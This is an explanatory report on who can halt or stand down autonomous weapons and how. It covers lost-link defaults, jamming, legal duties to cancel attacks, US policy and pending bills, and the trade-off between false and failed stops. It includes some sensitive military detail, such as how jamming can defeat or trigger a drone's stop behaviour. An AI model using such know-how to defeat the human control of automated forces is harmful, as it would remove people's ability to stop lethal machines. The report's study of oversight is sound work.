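# Emergency halt and stand-down authority over automated armed forces

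## What it means to stop an automated force

Emergency halt and stand-down authority is the power to make an armed force stop fighting. A halt is an immediate stop in an emergency, such as when a commander learns that the vehicles under attack are friendly and wants every weapon to stop firing within seconds. A stand-down is a slower return to a lower state of readiness, ordered, for example, after a ceasefire. Both are stop orders, a term for any command that ends or suspends the use of force, from holding fire to destroying the weapon itself. Armies have always needed such orders, but some weapons now run on software, with nobody at the trigger to receive them.

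An automated force consists of armed machines that can select and attack targets, or continue a mission, without a person approving each action. This definition is broader than the usual official ones. The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons as those that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted by Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the term has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse categories such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Whether a person or a program picked the target matters a great deal to lawyers, but less to anyone trying to stop the attack. Once the radio link is gone, a drone flying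 alone toward a target its pilot chose is as hard to call back as one that found the target itself.

### Automated forces in late 2026

The best-documented case is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones toward a gas station 14 km from the front line. The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. On the approach, software on a hobbyist's minicomputer selected what to hit, probably the propane tanks. One drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people.

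The evidence is good, though it all comes from one side. Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images and the targeting code because the computer was not encrypted. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the drone in the fatal strike does not appear in the article. How autonomous that drone was is also debatable, since people had picked the gas station as the target area. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) ranks it below another Russian model, the V2U, whose later variants also lack communications equipment. These caveats do not affect the main point here, which is that no stop order could reach the drones once they were in the air.

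What soldiers call last-mile autonomy is far more common. A pilot finds and designates a target, and software flies the final stretch, staying locked on the target even if jamming (drowning the radio signal in noise) cuts the link. Dozens of Ukrainian units use a drone of this type, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 meters, according to KJZZ's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). At 100 km/h, a plausible speed for a small attack drone, the pilot would have 18 seconds to call off the attack after the computer takes over, provided the link still works.

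Defensive guns are also becoming more automated. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and aims firearms at them automatically, though a person may still decide when to fire. The US Air Force has ordered two competing models of uncrewed jet into production, to fly beside its crewed fighters. It aims to have more than 150 by the end of the decade, and the first two had arrived at a Nevada base by late September. Hindustan Times reports that one model has switched between two companies' piloting software in mid-flight. Any stop built for that model therefore has to work under both.

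These are still exceptions. Salon finds no reliable count of AI-guided drones in Ukraine but estimates that they are a small percentage of the millions of drones both armies have used. A Ukrainian manufacturer has said that in a test about two years earlier, ten quadcopters sent to destroy whatever they encountered killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes that test as a one-off.

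The United States nevertheless intends to organize for such weapons on a large scale. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, under a four-star officer. It would join 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or task. The last one added was Space Command in 2019, as The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the new command would have "service-like authorities" and a target date of October 1, 2027, with an interim team, Project Agincourt, preparing for it.

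The command does not yet exist. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* called it a concept and noted a rival Senate proposal for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with narrower purchasing powers. Accounts differ on whether creating the command requires a statute. On one reading, the president can create it and notify Congress within 60 days, though its special budget powers may need legislation. Most recently, the project's two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, in a November 30 memo described in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

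Neither the mission statement nor the milestones in Vincent's account cover how to halt the machines. That could easily come later. But MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes West and Strasiser as writing that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems grow. A dependable way to stop a system will not count in its favor unless someone decides to score it.

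### Why a machine needs a mechanism

A human army can stop fighting in ways that nobody designed. Soldiers get tired. Some doubt an order, look at the people in front of them and refuse to fire. Others hear of a truce from a prisoner or a passing driver and put down their rifles before any signal arrives. These ways of stopping are unreliable. In a case famous for its rarity, Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines, fought on until 1974 because he thought the leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War were an enemy trick.

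Automated weapons do not have a soldier's reasons to stop fighting. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes drone software as a computing system that compares camera images with preloaded examples and steers toward a match, without an operator's grasp of the situation. If a program is trained to find propane tanks, a white flag or a truce announced by radio does not change how it scores an image unless an engineer has provided for it. Machines also do not tire. Some stop when their batteries run out, but a gun wired to the electricity grid does not have that limit.

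Automated forces can be more reliable than people in one respect. Soldiers sometimes shoot after a ceasefire, out of anger or fear, and a machine with a sound stop mechanism would not. This advantage depends on the machine having such a mechanism and on the mechanism working when the halt is ordered.

### The ladder of stops

"Stop" covers at least six different actions. In rising order of severity:

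- Hold fire: the machine may watch, track and move, but does not open fire.
- Cease fire: a machine that is already firing stops.
- Break off: it abandons the attack and moves away from the target.
- Return or land: it leaves the fight and goes to a set place, or comes down where it can.
- Power down: motors, sensors and weapons all switch off.
- Destroy: a built-in charge or a deliberate crash wrecks it.

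Armed services have their own meanings for some of these words, especially "hold fire", so allies who share an automated force would need to agree on definitions first. Each action also leaves some danger, which depends heavily on the machine.

| Stop | Drone in flight | Ground robot | Air-defense battery under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Stays overhead, armed and tracking | Stands with a loaded gun among people who may think it safe | Incoming missiles reach whatever the battery protects |
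| Cease fire | Bombs already released keep falling | Rounds already in the air land; the gun stays aimed | Interceptors already launched fly on; the raid continues |
| Break off | Carries its explosive over other people | Drives armed across ground it may not have mapped | Drops its tracks and needs time to find the attackers again |
| Return or land | Comes down armed, perhaps in enemy hands, or leads the enemy to its base | Approaches its own troops, who may shoot at it | Cannot defend anything while it packs up and moves |
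| Power down | Falls wherever it happens to be | Becomes an unguarded weapon that anyone can take or booby-trap | Radar goes dark, and restarting takes time the crew may not have |
| Destroy | Drops debris, and perhaps a live warhead | Scatters unexploded ammunition | Leaves the site without cover until a replacement arrives |

The first two rungs barely apply to a one-way attack drone. The drone is itself the munition, so it has no shot to withhold, and the mildest meaningful order is to break off the attack. It must then come down somewhere. The Zaporizhzhia drone killed people because it missed its target, and a drone that breaks off late over a city could also kill people when it comes down. According to Meduza, some of the drones in that attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact, which let Ukrainian investigators read their code. Landing a force on command in enemy territory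 exposes its software in the same way.

Any halt to a missile-defense battery during an attack, however limited, leaves its own side worse off until the attack ends. An order to hold fire is the least severe kind of halt, but it may be the deadliest for the people under the incoming missiles. Severity measures how much of the machine's activity ends, so it is a poor guide to how many people will be safe afterwards.

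The ways of stopping a force also differ in how easily someone can undo them. They range from a hold-fire order, which a commander can lift with a word, to self-destruction, which is permanent. The power to let a stopped force resume, called restart authority, need not belong to the person who stopped it.

Deciding what the order should apply to is a further complication. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the weapon now consists of the drone and the whole chain of software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If that is right, grounding every drone would still leave the software able to pass the same targets to artillery.

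### Three routes to a stop

A person can stop an automated force by sending an order, but only if the link is up, the receiver accepts the message as genuine, and the software or hardware acts on it. If any of these fails, the machine carries on.

Engineers can program a machine to act in a set way when it loses contact with its controller. Typically the controller sends a heartbeat, a signal repeated at short intervals, and the machine switches to its lost-link behavior when the signal stops arriving. A design is fail-safe if it goes into the less dangerous state when something breaks, for example by landing or flying home when contact is lost. A design that attacks, or keeps attacking, after losing contact is fail-deadly.

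The remaining method is expiry, in which permission to use force lapses at a set time unless someone renews it. This requires a trustworthy clock but no stop message.

No one could order the Zaporizhzhia drones to stop after launch, because they had no antenna to receive the order. A lost-contact default would have been meaningless, since the drones were out of contact from the moment of launch. A timer would have had to be very short to be useful, because at 100 km/h the drones could cover the 14 km from the front line in a little over eight minutes. In practice, the only place to stop that attack was on the ground before launch. A stop order could still have limited the attack, because the Russians launched their drones at the city in waves, and a commander who changed his mind could have kept the next wave from taking off.

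### Failed stops and false stops

A failed stop occurs when the force keeps fighting after a valid stop order, or when it should have stopped by itself. A false stop occurs when error, forgery or sabotage stops the force while its lawful commanders want it to continue. A commander who orders a halt and later regrets it has made a mistake, but the halt is neither a failed stop nor a false stop.

With any given equipment, reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose designers must choose how long a drone goes without receiving a heartbeat signal before it lands by default. The drone cannot determine why the signal was lost. It may be flying behind a hill, an enemy may be jamming the signal, or its headquarters may be trying to send a ceasefire order over a broken link.

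Suppose, for illustration, that harmless interruptions last two minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution. The share lasting longer than *T* minutes is then e^(−*T*/2). If the drone waits one minute before coming down, 61 percent of harmless interruptions cause a false stop. If it waits ten minutes, fewer than 1 percent do. But in ten minutes a drone flying at 100 km/h covers almost 17 km, which is farther than the distance from the front line to the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, and it may do so after the war has officially ended. A longer wait reduces false stops but lets the drone fly farther without contact, while a better radio would reduce both problems. An enemy who learns the waiting time can also bring the drone down by jamming its radio for slightly longer.

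How readily a drone should treat lost contact as an order to stop depends on the harm each kind of error would do. Jamming along the Ukrainian front is so heavy that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, Hindustan Times reports. A commander there who loses drones to false stops every day has good reason to want software that ignores silence, and UNN describes systems that take over when contact breaks and continue the programmed mission. On a tense but peaceful border, the greater danger is a drone that flies on when it should have stopped, because it could start a war, while an unnecessary landing loses only the drone.

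## Who can order a stop, under today's rules and under proposals

Designers decide how long a drone waits without contact before it stops, but law and military policy determine who may order a stop and who must. Existing rules give some people a duty to call off an attack and require some weapons to have an off switch. The rules rarely connect that duty to the switch, and almost none specifies who can stop a whole force.

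### The duty to call off an attack

The main treaty rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Under paragraph 2(b), an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

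The protocol binds more than 170 states, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel and India never joined. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in its 2005 study of customary law that every party to a conflict has the same duty to stop as far as feasible, even if it is not bound by the treaty.

Who bears the duty inside an army is less clear. The preceding paragraph of the article applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but paragraph 2(b) does not specify who must act. The usual reading is that it covers anyone able to stop the attack, from the general to the pilot. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack".

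The British reading seems to leave a gap for weapons that nobody can recall. Nobody could recall the Zaporizhzhia drones in flight, so on this view nobody breached the duty by letting them fly on. Gunners cannot recall a shell either, and no one thinks this makes artillery unlawful, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, and little can become apparent in that time. A bus full of civilians can arrive at the target during a drone's eight-minute flight, and the defenders can surrender while a drone circles for three hours.

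If a weapon cannot be recalled after launch, the better legal question is whether choosing it was justified. Article 57 requires planners to take all feasible precautions when they choose how to attack. A commander needs a reason to send a drone he cannot contact on a long flight over a city when he has another kind that he can contact. Heavy jamming might be a good reason, since it could block a recall order anyway. So the article does not ban weapons that cannot be recalled, but a longer flight makes choosing one harder to justify. The article also still applies to weapons that have not been launched, such as those in the next wave of the same attack.

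Article 57 protects civilians but not troops under fire from their own side. It also does not require anyone to call off a strike on a lawful target because a truce began during the flight, so that obligation has to come from the truce itself.

### The off switch in US policy

The most detailed published national policy is probably DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 to limit failures "that could lead to unintended engagements" (quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS). Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the January 2023 revision still requires commanders and operators to use these weapons with appropriate care and under the law of war.

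The 2023 text has provisions on deactivation, on ending engagements and on loss of control:

- The controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off.
- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before going on.
- Designers must include safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures that match the harm an unintended attack, or the loss of control to unauthorized people, could do.

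The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from picking new targets when communications failed.

These requirements cover equipment and do not give a named person the power to stop the weapon. A clear procedure for switching it off could mean a switch on the launcher, which is no use after launch. The directive defines operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it does not require supervision for every autonomous weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reads the policy as requiring, in practice, that commanders and operators keep the ability to intervene and override. That is a fair description of supervised weapons, but the directive does not clearly rule out a drone with no receiver for a stop command.

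President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a fierce argument in Washington over what the new version should contain. The September 3 deadline seems to have passed without a published revision, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use. The Pentagon may have changed the directive without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public.

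The presidential memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That definition would cover an immediate stop, but also slower fixes such as a software patch a week later. The memorandum also orders contract terms that prevent suppliers from disabling military AI, so companies could not hold the power to order a stop. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that accountability is to the chain of command, not to outside regulators.

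The April doctrine could change the human role more than the memorandum does. People now initiate the actions, but NDTV quotes the doctrine as describing future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person who only monitors doesn't decide whether an attack starts and can only stop it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

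### What states have promised one another

NATO's principles for military AI, adopted in 2021, include governability, which requires that people be able to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system when it behaves in unintended ways. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration includes a very similar safeguard. Neither text is legally binding, and neither specifies who should be able to deactivate the system.

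Both promises depend on the words "unintended behavior". If a government signs a ceasefire while its drones are hunting tanks as designed, it urgently needs them to stop, but neither promise clearly applies because the drones are not malfunctioning. The switch that stops a malfunctioning drone might also work in a ceasefire, but an army that tests it only on one faulty drone at a time will not learn whether it can recall ten thousand working ones.

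Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It wants limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of use for all other autonomous weapons, and human supervisors who can intervene and deactivate them in time.

States are trying to write such rules into treaty law under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its expert group has been negotiating a draft, known as the rolling text, and many states want it to require "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The Lieber Institute reports that over 70 states backed a binding standard of this type in March 2026. The US delegation rejected the word "control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

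The difference in wording matters for a stop power because a commander can test a drone thoroughly, choose its target well, and then launch it with no way to call it back. It would be odd to say that he still controls it after launch. The US argues that a fixed standard cannot fit every weapon, since a gun defending against drones may need less human input than a munition loitering over a city, and that adversaries would ignore the standard anyway. The point about defensive guns is fair, but it does not explain why a slow weapon over a city should lack a receiver for a stop order.

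The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which was supposed to decide the next steps, ended in Geneva before dawn on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed formal negotiations. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single objection can block them. Russia's procedural objections had already led to the cancellation of several meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

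The parties did agree on a two-year process in which a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had expressed support in a General Assembly committee the month before for negotiations. As these accounts describe it, the mandate leaves open whether every autonomous weapon must be able to receive a stop order, and from whom. An international rule on this is unlikely before 2028 and may be voluntary.

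### Seven possible holders

Until then, governments have to decide for themselves who can order a stop. The table below compares seven candidates. The times are rough estimates of how long each would need to decide and issue an order, excluding the time the order takes to reach the machines.

| Holder | What they could stop | Time to issue an order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The machines on one screen | Seconds | Too busy, or too trusting of the software |
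| Independent safety officer | Any machine the officer monitors | Seconds to minutes | May not see the threat that the machine is fighting |
| Field commander | A unit or a campaign | Minutes | Judges an attack that he or she ordered |
| Head of government | The whole national force | Minutes to hours | May be out of reach, or may want the war to go on |
| Legislature | A whole war | Weeks to months | Delay and veto |
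| Court | An operation that judges find unlawful | Days to years | Appeals, and governments that disobey |
| Ally | Usually its own contribution | Minutes to days | May pull out in the middle of a battle |

### Operators, safety officers and commanders

The operator is the obvious person to order an emergency halt. They are watching the machine, so they will often be the first to see that something has gone wrong, and a drone may hit its target before anyone else can order a stop.

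People with the authority to order a stop may not be able to give each strike enough attention to use it. The Lieber Institute describes how Israeli personnel in Gaza, facing tens of thousands of targets from an AI system called Lavender, often spent only twenty seconds on each and did little more than rubber-stamp it. Their job was to approve strikes, but someone working at that pace is also unlikely to notice a strike that should be halted. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that supervision collapses under realistic conditions, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment.

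In 2003, US Patriot air-defense batteries in Iraq and Kuwait shot down a British jet and an American one after the software mistook them for missiles. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. The crews had the authority to hold fire, but they had very little time to use it and saw no good reason to.

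Operators also see only part of the conflict. A sergeant watching six drones on a screen may not know that negotiators signed a truce an hour ago.

An independent safety officer would sit outside the unit that is fighting and get no credit for a successful strike. Rocket ranges already employ such officers. The nearest equivalent in current US proposals is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would bar the Pentagon from fielding weapons that select and engage targets without human supervision until the director certifies them. The review would have to include a hostile test under jamming and spoofing (sending the weapon false signals). The director would use this veto before the weapon enters service, not during a battle. The office may also struggle to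 do the work because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

Soldiers have good reasons to resist giving a safety officer the power to halt weapons during a battle. The officer might see a gun firing near a village and halt it without seeing the attack it was holding off. Commanders would also answer for battles that someone else could interrupt, which fits badly with a policy that places accountability in the chain of command. A narrower power might be workable if the officer could halt a machine only for listed reasons, such as the machine leaving its assigned area, because the commander would know in advance what could trigger a halt.

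Field commanders hold most of the power to order a stop today, and there are good reasons to leave it with them. They see more of the battle than an operator does, they can order several units to stop at once, and military law already makes them answerable for what their forces do. The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* describes a bill that would write the commander's role into law by requiring the Pentagon to name an accountable commander for each engagement. That commander would retain "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

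One objection is that the person who ordered an attack is poorly placed to decide that it was a mistake. Another is that a drone could belong to one four-star headquarters while fighting for another. This could happen under the Senate's version of a robotics command, which Liang reports would train forces and write doctrine but employ its machines "through other combatant commands". The regional commander would normally give the order to stop. But if the software is at fault, the people who understand it work for the robotics command, and the same fault may be present in every region where the drone is in use.

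### The head of government

A ceasefire is a political decision, and only a country's top leaders can apply it to every command at once. In June 2019 President Trump said that he had called off a strike on Iran ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that about 150 people might die. The order took effect because crews and officers were waiting for his decision.

In May 2026 the United States told the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop for "the President's decisions to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment", according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Few public documents tie ending the use of force, as well as starting it, to a particular office. The Senate's draft defense bill would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from a decision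 to call off a launch or detonation.

A president cannot order an emergency halt to a few drones in time, because they will have landed or exploded before an aide has explained the problem. A leader can also be asleep, cut off from communications or dead. The political danger is that a head of government who wants to continue an unlawful or hopeless war will not order a stop. The case for giving some power to legislatures and courts depends on that possibility.

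### Congress, the courts and the bombing of Cambodia

A US bombing campaign tested both institutions in the summer of 1973. The Paris accords had taken American troops out of Vietnam, but US aircraft were still bombing Cambodia to help its government against the Khmer Rouge. In June, Congress passed a bill that cut off money for the bombing at once. President Nixon vetoed it, and the House fell 35 votes short of overriding him. But the fiscal year was ending and the government needed new funds, which gave Congress leverage. Nixon accepted a compromise and signed it on July 1. It cut off the money on August 15, so Congress's order to stop took effect 45 days after he signed it.

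In Holtzman v. Schlesinger, Elizabeth Holtzman, a first-term member of Congress from Brooklyn, and several Air Force officers sued Defense Secretary James Schlesinger over the bombing of Cambodia. On July 25, 1973, Orrin Judd, a federal judge in New York, ruled that Congress had never authorized the bombing and ordered the military to end it. He delayed the order for two days so that the government could appeal.

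On July 27 an appeals court suspended the order. Holtzman asked Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall to lift the suspension, and on August 1 he refused, although he thought the courts might eventually find the bombing unlawful. Her side then went to Justice William O. Douglas, who held a hearing in Yakima, Washington, and restored Judd's order on August 4. Within hours Marshall consulted the other justices by telephone and suspended it again. On August 8 the appeals court ruled, two to one, that the matter was a political question for Congress and the president.

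The aircraft flew throughout. Days after Marshall's second ruling, a B-52 mistakenly bombed the government-held town of Neak Luong, killing more than 130 people. The bombing ended on August 15, the date Congress had set.

So a legislature can stop a war, if slowly. The 1973 funding cut-off worked because bombing needs fresh fuel, bombs and pay every day, and because Nixon obeyed the law. An automated force might need much less, since a sentry gun can run for a long time on very little money once the army has bought, armed and installed it. A careless funding ban might even make things worse, because it could end the operators' pay while the guns are still running. A modern version of the 1973 law would have to both order the military to deactivate the machines and fund the work.

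Later that year, Congress tried to formalize its power with the War Powers Resolution, passed over Nixon's veto. The law generally requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal, unless Congress authorizes them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the Libya campaign did not count as "hostilities" under this law, partly because American forces faced little risk. A president with an automated force could make that argument much more often.

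Courts seem a weaker choice after the Cambodia case. Judges are independent, and Judd was willing to rule against a president in wartime, but the order changed from day to day depending on which judge had ruled last. If Douglas's ruling had reached the bombers directly, they would have stopped and started again within a day, and each restart of an automated force carries risks. It would be safer for a judge to order the defense secretary to stop the force through the usual chain of command, but this works only if the government obeys. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia continued them.

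### Allies

NATO air operations provide a working model for stop authority within an alliance. A contributing country can appoint a "red card holder", an officer who may withdraw that country's aircraft from a mission that would break its national rules. The officer cannot withdraw other countries' aircraft. This lets governments with different laws fight together, and each can pull out of a mission without having to persuade the others.

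The arrangement is harder to apply to machines that share software and pass targets to one another. If one country withdraws its drones but leaves their sensors connected, it may still be helping with the strike it refused to join. If it disconnects everything, its partners could lose their view of the battlefield without warning. An ally that hosts the force has a strong claim to more than a red card, because the drones fly over its towns. But a host with a code to stop the entire force could use it to settle an unrelated dispute, and each additional government that holds a code gives an enemy another chance to steal one.

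### Bills before the US Congress

Most current US proposals would leave the power to order a stop with operators and commanders, and require weapons that let them use it. The most advanced is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, approved by the committee on June 10, 2026. Liang reports that the draft would require systems to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene in or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The Pentagon would also keep a record of failures and near misses. The draft, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), would require designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility".

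Much of the draft comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Office of Senator Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026) presents the bill as a way to match speed with care. The bill would require operators to keep a means to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show "unintended or illegal behavior". This is broader than NATO's principle because it covers illegal behavior. An attack that breaks a ceasefire could qualify even if the machine is working as intended, though lawyers might first have to settle whether the attack is illegal.

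The committee also took substantial parts of Kelly's bill, but the wording leaves a loophole in the stop requirement. Weapons would need mechanisms that let commanders or operators end the use of force, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could leave out the antenna and then argue that a stop is not appropriate given the design. The design exception is reasonable for some weapons, such as artillery shells, which cannot be recalled once fired. A better draft would list the exempt weapons or set a flight length below which the requirement does not apply.

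Kelly's clause on manual control calls for fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take over when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". That could work for a gun with a soldier beside it, but a drone 14 km away cannot receive manual commands while enemy jamming blocks its radio signal.

Other bills regulate the start of an attack. Under the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a Pentagon under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve uses such as lethal targeting in writing. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use. For five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use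 AI. In the Office of Representative Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the sponsors say no machine should decide by itself to kill a person. But the "or" in the bill means that oversight alone would be enough, and a person can oversee an attack without being able to end it. The bill's text, the Office of Representative Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), exempts defenses against missiles and other incoming weapons, and would add to Directive 3000.09 rather than replace it.

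ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks Congress to give members of the armed forces the final decision on lethal autonomous weapons. ARI's longer paper recommends that the law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive this minimum, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

A fixed number of seconds is easy to test and hard to reinterpret, unlike "appropriate levels of human judgment". But five seconds is very short. The Israeli personnel who became rubber stamps reportedly had about 20. The proposal, in outline, also doesn't address simultaneous attacks. If 60 drones each find a target at the same moment and one operator spends five seconds on each, the last decision comes five minutes later. If the operator gets only five seconds for all 60, that leaves less than a tenth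 of a second per target, which is too short for a real decision.

At a distance, a decision window also works only if the drone can show the operator what it sees and wait for an answer. ARI itself says that broken communications are the strongest military argument for autonomy. If contact were lost, the drone would have to hold its fire until contact returned, or the commander would have to sign a waiver. On a front with constant jamming, waivers could easily become normal practice. The window also comes before the weapon fires, so it does not help someone who learns of a mistake once the drone is diving.

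None of these bills was law by mid-November. Liang writes that the House committee's version of the defense bill is sparser and mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own directive. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the final bill's future as uncertain, with Congress back from the elections and short of time. Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee once the new Congress meets in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). That would give the Senate's language a well-placed sponsor next year if it is dropped from this year's bill.

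## Whether stopping should need fewer approvals than starting

Once a government has chosen who can stop a force, it must decide how many of them have to agree. Intuitively, starting an attack should take several people and stopping it only one. A wrongful attack kills people, and nobody can undo that. A wrongful pause usually causes a delay, and the force can carry on once someone notices the error. On this view, it makes sense to accept more wrongful pauses in exchange for fewer wrongful attacks. How good the trade is depends on how many wrongful pauses it adds, how many wrongful attacks it prevents, and what the force is doing when it stops.

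### Three people who can order a stop

Suppose three officials share the power to halt an automated force. Whenever the force should keep going, each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly trying to stop it. Whenever it should stop, each has a 10 percent chance of being unable to act, perhaps because of a dead radio. Assume for now that their errors are independent.

- If any one official may stop the force, a false stop occurs unless all three refrain, so its probability is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. A failed stop requires all three to be unable to act, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1 percent.
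- If two of the three must agree, a false stop requires at least two wrongful votes: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. A failed stop occurs when at least two are unable to act: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent.
- If all three must agree, the chance of a false stop is one in a million, but the chance of a failed stop is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

The same calculation applies to starting an attack. Requiring all three to approve almost eliminates wrongful attacks but also blocks 27 percent of justified ones.

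The choice between one approval and two depends heavily on how often the force needs to stop. Suppose it needs to stop on one occasion in a hundred. Over a hundred occasions, letting any one official stop the force prevents 0.027 failed stops compared with the two-of-three rule, but adds about 2.9 false ones. Requiring only one approval is therefore worthwhile only if a failed stop does at least 108 times as much harm as a false stop. That could easily be true for drones heading for a hospital by mistake, if a false stop would lose only a few minutes. It probably would not be true for a missile-defense battery guarding a city.

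These figures also assume that the officials fail independently. Suppose instead that half of each official's 10 percent chance of failing comes from a shared cause, such as a network failure that cuts off all three. Then all three fail together 5 percent of the time, and otherwise each fails about 5.3 percent of the time. For false stops, the shared cause could be a forged report that fools everyone. The last two columns below show the results when half of each kind of error has a shared cause.

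| Approvals needed to stop | False stop | Failed stop | False stop, half of errors shared | Failed stop, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3% | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% | 0.5% | 19% |

Failed stops become 50 times as likely under the any-one rule, which loses almost all of its advantage over the two-of-three rule. Adding officials would not help, because a thousand people on the same network would still fail together 5 percent of the time. Giving one of the three officials a separate radio and a separate source of information would help more.

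### Anyone can call a cease-fire on a firing range

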